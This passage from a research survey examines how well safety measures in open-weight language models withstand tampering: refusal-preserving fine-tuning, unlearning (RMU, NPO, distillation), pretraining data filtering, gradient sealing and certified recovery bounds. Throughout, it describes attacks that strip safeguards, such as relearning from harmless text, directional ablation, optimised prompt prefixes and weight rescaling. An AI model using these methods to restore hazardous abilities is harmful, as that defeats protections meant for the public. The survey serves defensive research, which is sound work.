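A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can do more, because it also controls the training program. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, propose a defence called SafeHold that depends on this control. They first fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples each, after which the models complied with at least 97 per cent of a set of harmful cybersecurity requests. A simple classifier reading the models' activations could still tell harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, so the information needed to refuse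 was still there but no longer led to refusals.

Protecting the start of the answer would not have been enough either. Another experiment covered 32 requests for which a fine-tuned model still assigned a probability of at least 90 per cent to opening with a refusal. For 22 of them, the model began to refuse but then produced harmful content. Kazdan and colleagues had seen the same pattern after openly harmful fine-tuning.

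SafeHold therefore protects both the opening and the rest of the refusal. Before training, the provider prepares eight harmful requests with suitable refusals. While the model trains on the customer's data, SafeHold keeps the model's predictions for the first token in response to these requests close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. It also trains the model on every token of the full refusals. SafeHold lowered the attack success rate by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning, and beat five other defences by 24 to 71 points. The defended models refused only 2.7 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and did better on a coding test than models fine-tuned without the defence.

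These gains are much larger than those from the defences built into released weights. However, the published results for SafeHold, VaccineBooster and ART come from each method's developers, and the first outside tests of RepNoise and TAR exposed weaknesses in both. SafeHold also cannot protect open-weight models, because anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy can leave the frozen reference and the eight requests out of the training.

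## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only hide it?

Most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge rather than remove it. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, whereas true unlearning would leave nothing for an attacker to recover with any prompt or edit. But researchers have repeatedly restored supposedly unlearned facts by fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain them, which would be impossible if the facts were gone.

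### How unlearning methods work

A developer starts with a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, write the usual objective as minimising

L_forget + α · L_retain,

where α sets the balance. Methods differ mainly in their choice of L_forget.

Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set. Its L_forget is log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to text y given context x, so minimizing it makes the forget set less likely. Because this logarithm has no lower limit, training can diverge and damage the rest of the model.

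Negative preference optimisation (NPO) fixes this with

L_forget = (2/β) · log(1 + (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^β),

where π₀ is the original model and β controls how smoothly the pressure fades. This term can't fall below zero. With β at 1, once a text has a hundredth of its original probability, the push to make it even less likely has dropped to about 2 per cent of its initial strength.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP test, works on activations instead of probabilities:

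L_forget = ‖h(x) − c · u‖²,

where h(x) is the model's activations at one layer, u is a random direction fixed in advance, and c sets its length. Hazardous text then produces activations that are useless to later layers, while L_retain keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values. The resulting model typically answers hazardous questions with gibberish.

A fourth approach tries to make a model's activations alike for wanted and unwanted text. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) train a small second network to tell toxic from harmless text by the language model's activations, and train the language model to make that network fail. Their method resisted relearning better than older methods, but they tested it on toxic language in GPT-2 and Gemma 2B, which is quite different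 from hazardous knowledge in a large model.

### The relearning test

*K-Bench* (2026) points out that such methods rest on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions show how much knowledge is left. A relearning test checks this assumption by fine-tuning the unlearned model and measuring how much knowledge returns. If the training text contains the forgotten facts, the result is ambiguous because the model may have learned them again. If the text neither contains the facts nor makes them possible to guess, any facts that return must already have been in the weights.

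Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed the cleanest version of this test. They define removal precisely. If Y is the correct answer to a question and U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, then the information is gone when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should be no different, apart from random variation in training.

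Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, chosen so that knowing some of them is almost no help in working out the others. Then they fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). The fine-tuning should undo any general tendency to withhold such facts, but it can't teach the model the facts used in the test.

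They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Each was set to cost at most 5 per cent of the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

The rate was at least 88 per cent for every method on all three sets of facts learned in pretraining: the historical years, general knowledge, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Even when RMU was applied heavily enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25 per cent, retraining brought back most of the years.

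The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing alone scores 25 per cent. If the original model scored 70 per cent, a model with no knowledge left would have a recovery rate of 36 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent would then put the unlearned model about four fifths of the way from guessing to its original score, which is still most of the knowledge.

The results were different for invented facts. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random names paired with random birth years, then unlearned those pairs. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the pairs reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining, so the facts used for retraining revealed little about the test facts. Knowledge added by a short round of fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from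 pretraining. Many unlearning experiments use invented facts for convenience, which may make the methods look more robust than they are.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. If unlearning had hidden each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case by training a model to withhold some people's birthdays while still giving others. Retraining raised accuracy on the withheld birthdays from 35 to 83 per cent, so the test detected hidden knowledge in at least this case. The test also relies on the facts being independent, so it is unsuitable for skills such as programming.

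### Relearning from harmless text

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning with refusal training. They used three versions of the open-weight model Zephyr-7B: one treated with RMU, one treated with NPO, and one trained to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics. The original model answered 64.4 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The table gives the percentages for the three treated models.

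| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ten texts from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Pruning selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

Before any attack, the refusal-trained model scored as low on WMDP as the unlearned ones, although refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge. The test counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the low score didn't come only from marking refusals wrong. A low WMDP score therefore can't show whether a model's knowledge is missing or only hidden.

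RMU was less robust than refusal training to every attack in the table. The most effective attack on RMU was a form of directional ablation that estimates each direction by comparing the original and unlearned models' activations. NPO was the most robust, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign of deeper unlearning, but it lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1 to 52.1 per cent. RMU lowered the score by only one point. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set texts fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models.

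Multiple-choice scores could exaggerate what an attacker would gain, so it matters whether written answers recover too. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on general information from public articles, after checking that this information didn't answer any of the test questions. An AI judge then scored the models' written answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. In one set of experiments, unlearning with gradient difference reduced the average to 1.09 and fine-tuning raised it to 5.2, while unlearning with NPO reduced it to 1 and fine-tuning raised it to 5.08. For the model unlearned with RMU, fine-tuning easily restored multiple-choice answers but not the ability to complete sentences.

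Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning makes each word of a text less likely but leaves the links between the words intact. In a small experiment, they trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced that pair. They then fine-tuned it on the parts of the lists that ended at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never followed "Anthony" in the new training text. The model still produced the pair in 100 per cent of tests when the original text had contained it seven times, in 23 per cent when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once.

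The relearning text may not need to share a subject with the forgotten facts. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that similar sentence structure mattered more. They made models unlearn the full names of invented authors. In one comparison, fine-tuning on other facts about the same authors restored none of the names, but fine-tuning on questions about different authors' names restored them after a few updates. The researchers also repeated an earlier study that had attributed relearning to shared topics. When they gave every text the same number of training steps, most of the advantage of related texts disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the character.

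These models seem to have partly learned to avoid a kind of question, and training them to answer similar questions seems to have undone this. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning made the knowledge harder to recover. But their main tests used invented facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning, so rewording might work less well on knowledge from pretraining.

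### Attempts at deeper unlearning

Some researchers have tried to make unlearning more durable by changing different parts of a model's activations. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, split the activations for the forget set into components, ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. They found that existing methods mainly alter the few dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90 per cent of those changes. Their simplified analysis gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along component k as roughly

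1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T),

where σₖ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. Suppose c · σₖ² is 0.5 for a dominant component and 0.005 for a minor one. After ten steps, relearning would have reversed 99 per cent of the change in the dominant component but only 5 per cent in the minor one. After 1,000 steps, it would have reversed 99 per cent of the change in the minor one as well. The formula therefore predicts a delay, although the paper also argues that an attacker can't reliably reconstruct minor components even with unlimited steps.

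Their method removes the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, which shifts the changes towards minor ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally answered 57.6 per cent of the WMDP computer-security questions correctly. RMU lowered the score to 28.7 per cent, and relearning raised it to 54.6. The best combination of methods lowered the original score to 25.9 per cent, and relearning raised it only to 31.6. On biology, the best combination gave 22.8 per cent before relearning and 26.4 after. The model's MMLU score fell by less than a point in both cases.

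This is the strongest result among the newer methods, because the test used knowledge from pretraining and the model kept its general abilities. But much of the improvement came from two older techniques in the combination. Without the new step, the computer-security score after relearning was 37.2 per cent, and adding the new step to plain RMU lowered that score only from 54.6 to 53.9. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks for later work, along with the question of whether storing the weights at lower precision revives the knowledge.

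Choi and colleagues keep the existing objectives but change how each training step alters a weight matrix. They write the gradient as G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strength of the gradient along each of its main directions, and replace G with UVᵀ. If the strengths are 10 and 0.1, an ordinary gradient step moves the weights 100 times as far along the first direction as along the second, while the new step moves them equally far along both. Spreading the change more evenly might make it harder to undo.

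After relearning on a random tenth of the forget set, models unlearned with this kind of step recovered less of the forgotten text than models unlearned with the standard one. This held for gradient difference, NPO and RMU. But the test was small and used invented facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that tests of this kind can overstate robustness. Hazardous-knowledge scores on WMDP fell after unlearning, but the results don't show whether they would stay low after an attack.

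In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) in effect use directional ablation as a defence. They insert matrices of the form I − QᵀQ after some layers, where the rows of Q are directions associated with the unwanted material. In a test on school biology with Llama 2 7B, accuracy on the unlearned topic was 38.3 per cent after five passes of relearning on related topics, compared with 50.6 per cent for the best existing method. However, anyone with the weights could delete the inserted matrices unless the developer had first multiplied them into the neighbouring weights.

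### Copying the behaviour into a new model

The trouble may be that all these methods start from weights that already contain the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this by training one small model on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's predictions until the two gave almost identical outputs on both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle, so it had kept something useful for Korean that its outputs didn't reveal.

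They also trained a model with random initial weights to reproduce the oracle's predictions, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. All three models behaved almost identically before the fine-tuning, so the difference in learning speed came from the weights they started with. This is direct evidence that a model's parameterisation can determine how much fine-tuning an attack needs, even when its behaviour doesn't.

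A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge normally has no oracle, but can instead distill an unlearned model, which means training a new model to reproduce its predictions. The new model learns from those predictions, so it mostly doesn't acquire knowledge that never shows up in them. Distilled models relearned Korean in one experiment, and multiplication and division in another, much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning. In some cases they were nearly as slow as models that had never seen the material.

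Distilling into random weights costs about as much as training a model from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it through distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the original weights to replace, and β scales the noise. A larger α removes more hidden knowledge but makes the repair more expensive. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining without the unwanted material, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing cost. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires someone to sort all of it.

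The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. With Gemma-2-2B and an α of 0.25, UNDO slowed relearning on WMDP but lowered the model's MMLU score by almost five points, and other methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and ability. At an α of 0.6, which worked well in the smaller experiments, the repair failed and the MMLU score fell to 25 per cent, the same as guessing.

Lee and colleagues blame insufficient training. They repaired Gemma-2-2B on 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of the amount used to pretrain it. The smaller experiments had needed 20 to 35 per cent, which for Gemma-2-2B would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. A large developer could afford this, especially one that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run, but these experiments don't show that the method scales.

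### Is slower recovery worth having?

Unlearning could still be useful even if it only delays recovery. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making dangerous knowledge hard enough to reach. This standard is reasonable for a model whose users can't change its weights, which is the situation RMU was designed for. Meeting this standard can also be enough to protect against accidents, if the unlearning survives ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text.

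An attacker who has the weights is harder to stop. For most of the methods tested, training on public articles or a few harmless texts was enough to restore the knowledge, so the attacker wouldn't need to find dangerous documents. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods, which suggests that unlearning often delays an attacker very little. Whoever restores the knowledge can also share the altered weights, so others don't have to repeat the work.

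Henderson and colleagues proposed measuring how much computing a released model still saves an attacker. How long a delay would be worthwhile depends on that saving. RMU removes almost none of it if ten texts can reverse the unlearning, while distillation in the small models removed most of the advantage that hidden knowledge gave.

The usual tests may also understate the delay, because they measure whether the model can answer correctly again rather than whether it can give useful help. Łucki and colleagues found some prompt prefixes that got the RMU model talking normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that restored the highest test scores didn't always restore its ability to hold a conversation.

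## Is it better never to teach the dangerous knowledge?

A developer can keep dangerous material out of the pretraining text, so that the model has nothing to unlearn. In published tests, models trained this way have withstood far more fine-tuning than models treated with unlearning, but they are still cheap to attack. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run of the best-known attack on a filtered language model costs about $50 in computing, for someone who already has suitable training text. Filtering also works much better against some dangers than others.

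### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues set out to train models that know little of the biology that could help someone make a weapon, by filtering the pretraining data. Their filter first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it rates as probably hazardous. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

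O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that this filter catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents but that only 44 per cent of what it removes is hazardous. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

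A model can score far above chance on the WMDP biology questions without any knowledge of biology, because always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test that doesn't show the model the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on this version.

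### What the filtered models withstood

The 10,000-step attack mentioned earlier fine-tuned the models on two passes through the hazardous documents (305 million tokens). Two runs updated all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted this attack better than models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations for hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to revive.

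By the rule of thumb used earlier, an attack of this size costs

C ≈ 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

about a thousand times as much as the hypothetical attack on an 8B model's refusals. O'Brien and colleagues still accept that this isn't much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the training text to be the real obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and those are fairly harmless stand-ins for the material an attacker would want.

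How much protection this gives depends on how hard the missing data is to find. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and left viral proteins out of the training data. Their largest filtered model, with 3 billion weights, became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but not in other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost abilities, and the most expensive one cost $47 to $79 to restore. The sequences came from a public database, so they would have been easy to find.

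A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, and the combination resisted several other attacks better than either defence alone. But no model withstood being fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

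O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model's help. This is reassuring if the model only repeats the passage, but less so if the model can combine many papers and work out what to do next.

They also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods, by training on hazardous documents that another model had rewritten to be wrong. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

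### Does the resistance depend on how the weights are written?

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argued that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the particular weights that happen to implement the models. Their experiment uses a simple property of attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. For each pair of tokens, the model computes a query vector q with one matrix and a key vector k with another, and uses their product q · k to set how strongly one token draws on the other. Multiplying the query matrix by a number α and dividing the key matrix by α changes nothing, because

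(αq) · (k/α) = q · k.

The rescaled model gives exactly the same answers as before. The change takes only one pass over the two sets of weights, with no training or data.

But it does affect how quickly the model learns. Suppose that two weights, a and b, influence a model only through their product. One step of ordinary gradient descent then changes the product by an amount proportional to a² + b². The pairs 4 and 1, 8 and 0.5, and 2 and 2 all have a product of 4, but their sums of squares are 17, 64.25 and 8. The same step therefore changes the product almost four times as much for 8 and 0.5 as for 4 and 1, and only about half as much for 2 and 2.

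Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned both the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered one, each with and without rescaling. They trained on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions for 293 updates and held back 100 for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, which differed only in the order of the training questions. The last column is the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions reached 60 per cent.

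| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Held-out accuracy (%) | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, α = 8 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

Rescaling let the filtered model learn the training questions as quickly as the unfiltered one. It also made the unfiltered model learn them more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had seen all the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once parameterisation is taken into account.

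The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. On the held-out questions, which measure knowledge better than the training questions do, rescaling closed only about three fifths of the gap between the two released models. With only 100 questions and three runs, the remaining 6-point gap could be real or due to chance. Rosati and colleagues also report no attempt to speed up the unfiltered model. If some value of α would have made it learn faster too, a gap might have reopened.

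The attack was also very different from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It trained the models on the test's own questions for a few hundred updates, while O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on scientific documents for up to 10,000 steps. Even before any rescaling, the filtered model needed only 25 more updates than the unfiltered one to reach 60 per cent, so filtering gave little advantage for rescaling to erase. Some of the questions can also be answered without knowing any biology, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to spot the right option. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored about as well on the full set as the released filtered model did on the held-out questions.

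The runs were also limited to one budget, one learning rate and plain gradient descent. Many attackers would use a method that adjusts the step size for each weight, and rescaling may affect such methods differently. Rosati and colleagues restrict the finding to "these runs and budget".

The result still matters for anyone who measures resistance in training steps. An attacker can rescale a model with almost no effort, so a developer who tests only the weights as released may overestimate how many steps an attack needs. This agrees with the paper's theorem that the amount of information removed from a model cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery. Repeating the 10,000-step attack with the best rescaling for each model would show how much of the original advantage remains.

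### Other filters, and larger models

Anthropic has tested a filter for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant drop on the tests of harmless abilities. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, because guessing already gives 25 per cent:

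1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with, so this result is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a highly capable model. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

They also found that a classifier can score well and still make a poor filter. The classifier that did best on their labelled examples was a large model following written instructions. When they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, filtering slightly increased hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. They suggest that the labelled examples, which a model had written, were too different from real pretraining documents.

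Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents discards less harmless text. Short passages matter because models can learn from them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They tried to keep medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to a fine-tuning attack as a leading unlearning method.

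The effect of filtering grew with model size, both in this experiment and in the protein models. This can happen even when filtered models improve with size, as long as unfiltered models improve faster. In the protein models, the correlation between predictions about mutations in viral proteins and laboratory results rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, and by 0.071 with it.

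Larger models may also learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether such models need more extensive filtering. They also cite a 2025 finding that one kind of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI's documentation for the model says the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

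### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues train the model on the unwanted text but try to confine what it learns from that text to a few weights, which the developer deletes after training. They tested this on a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the remaining text, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The rest of the text could change any weight.

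This method copes better with labelling mistakes than filtering does. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change them more than it changes the other weights. In a smaller experiment, the unwanted subject was Spanish, and 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish.

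In the Wikipedia experiment, the model had to be fine-tuned on 92 million tokens of biology before its predictions matched those of an unfiltered model. The original training text contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so the attacker had to supply about two thirds of that amount. A model trained with a filter that also removed neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry needed the same 92 million tokens, while one that had undergone unlearning with RMU needed 13 million. The experiment's method took roughly 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted text, because the model was too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP.

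The developer gets two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to several subjects, with a separate removable module for each. A single model of this kind behaved much like five models trained on separately filtered data.

These methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead try to move a finished model's hazardous knowledge into parts that can be deleted. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They add copies of the experts used most for hazardous text, then train the model further, updating only the copies on hazardous text and only the original experts on general text. Finally, they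 delete the copies and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

In a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights, deleting the experts lowered accuracy on WMDP biology by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than three points. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent. When the best of the older unlearning methods was used instead, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, close to the original model's 83.2.

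This large difference is probably better evidence about fine-tuning by developers than about fine-tuning by attackers. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer restores the removable experts before ordinary fine-tuning, so that they can absorb hazardous knowledge, and deletes them again afterwards. Someone who downloads the reduced model doesn't have those experts and can fine-tune it on hazardous text.

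### Gradient sealing

Another proposal is to prepare a model so that it has trouble learning a chosen subject later, whether or not it knows the subject now. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, do this by weakening the signal that fine-tuning relies on. Many units in a language model pass their input u through a function φ that is almost flat when u is very negative. The gradient for the weights feeding such a unit is

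c · φ′(u) · h,

where h is the activations coming in, φ′(u) is the slope of the function, and c depends on the rest of the model. For the function used in Llama and Qwen models, the slope is 0.5 at u = 0 and about 0.0004 in size at u = −10. A unit held that far down hardly learns anything.

The developer chooses the units by briefly training a disposable copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject and noting which units' inputs rise most. Training then restarts from the original weights and pushes those inputs down whenever the model processes such examples. This training also makes forbidden answers less likely and preserves ordinary abilities.

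The results are modest. In tests with facts about invented authors, the attackers and the defenders used different facts about the same people. The score measured how much of the forbidden answers the model could reproduce while keeping at least 90 per cent of its utility. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the defence lowered the highest score during the attack from 50.1 to 27.9 out of 100, while the best rival defence lowered it to 30.5. For a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights, the score was 98.4 with the defence and 98.5 without it. Even when the developer had prepared the Qwen model with exactly the facts that the attacker used, the score reached 96.1.

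After 125 steps of an attack, a defended 7B model scored 34.1 per cent on WMDP biology, compared with 34.8 for plain RMU and 65.4 for the undefended model. Łucki and colleagues had already restored most of the biology knowledge of an RMU-treated Zephyr-7B, the same kind of model, with only ten harmless texts, so the attack here was probably too weak to show which defences would last. The defence also leaves the chosen units far from sealed, since their average slope on the forbidden subject fell by only about 24 per cent in a 2B model.

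### Which dangers does filtering suit?

Filtering seems to work best on dangerous facts that appear in only a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with tendencies, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. They cite two studies in which removing toxic and other harmful text from the training data sometimes left models less robust after safety training. A model can be rude without precise knowledge, and some exposure to harmful text may help it learn what to avoid. Factual subjects needn't pose the same problem, since Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

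Biology fits this description fairly well. Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases open-weight models, argues in its statement *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that much biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as protocols, conditions and reagents, which a model has to get from particular documents because it can't easily work them out. But the company calls whether filtering would work an open research question, since a capable model might work out what the filter removed. Filtering can also hamper legitimate science, as Chen and colleagues found when an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

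Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders both need to read code, find mistakes in it and write programs that test them. Casper and colleagues therefore doubt that filtering can separate the two uses cleanly. Jin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both lowered models' scores on the WMDP questions about computer security. But those are multiple-choice questions about facts, and a model could do badly on them and still be good at finding flaws in a program that someone shows it.

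The ability to use information in the prompt matters more in hacking than in biology, because the code under attack is part of the prompt. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Removing hacking manuals from the training data might make a model less familiar with known techniques, but if hacking skill comes mostly from general programming ability, a filter strong enough to prevent it would also have to remove much of the code that makes the model useful to programmers.

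## Can resistance to fine-tuning be guaranteed?

Nobody has proved that an open-weight model will resist fine-tuning by an attacker who is free to alter its weights first. The existing proofs either cover attackers who follow a fixed procedure or show that a certain kind of guarantee is impossible. Researchers want proofs because defences that do well in short tests tend to fail when the attack continues. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) followed 72 fine-tuning runs on defended models, and every run ended with a more harmful model than the one released.

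### Recovery time and certificates

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati and colleagues define what a guarantee would be. Write L(θₜ) for the model's error on the harmful task after t training steps. The recovery time is

τ = the smallest t at which the average of L(θₜ) is at most ε,

where ε is the error at which the analyst considers the harmful ability restored, and the average is over the attack's random choices. If the error never falls that far, τ is infinite. A certificate is a number B, calculated from the released model, such that

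B ≤ τ for every attack in a stated family.

If the certified bound B is 5,000 steps, no attack in the family can succeed in fewer, including attacks that nobody has tried. Testing can't establish this, because a successful attack only puts an upper limit on τ, the fewest steps in which any attack in the family can succeed. A certified bound of one step is worthless because every attack takes at least one.

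The family of attacks a certificate covers matters as much as its bound, B. If attackers can rescale the weights before training, a useful family has to include rescaling, and B has to hold for the most vulnerable version of the model they can reach. A certificate measured in training steps also doesn't cover attacks that involve no training, such as the edits and prefilled answers that Kuo and colleagues used against TAR and SEAM.

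### Making training unstable

One way to slow an attacker is to make the error curve more sharply as the weights change. Take a single weight x with an error of ½cx², where c is the curvature. The gradient is cx, so a step with learning rate η turns x into

x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x.

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature c of 2, each step multiplies the error x by 0.8, so it shrinks. If c is 30 instead, each step multiplies x by −2, so x overshoots zero by more each time. Training is stable only when η is below 2/c. A language model has a different curvature in each direction, and in ordinary gradient descent the sharpest one limits the learning rate for all of them. If the sharpest curvature is extreme, the attacker needs a learning rate so small that the updates have no effect. Many language models stop learning at learning rates below about one millionth.

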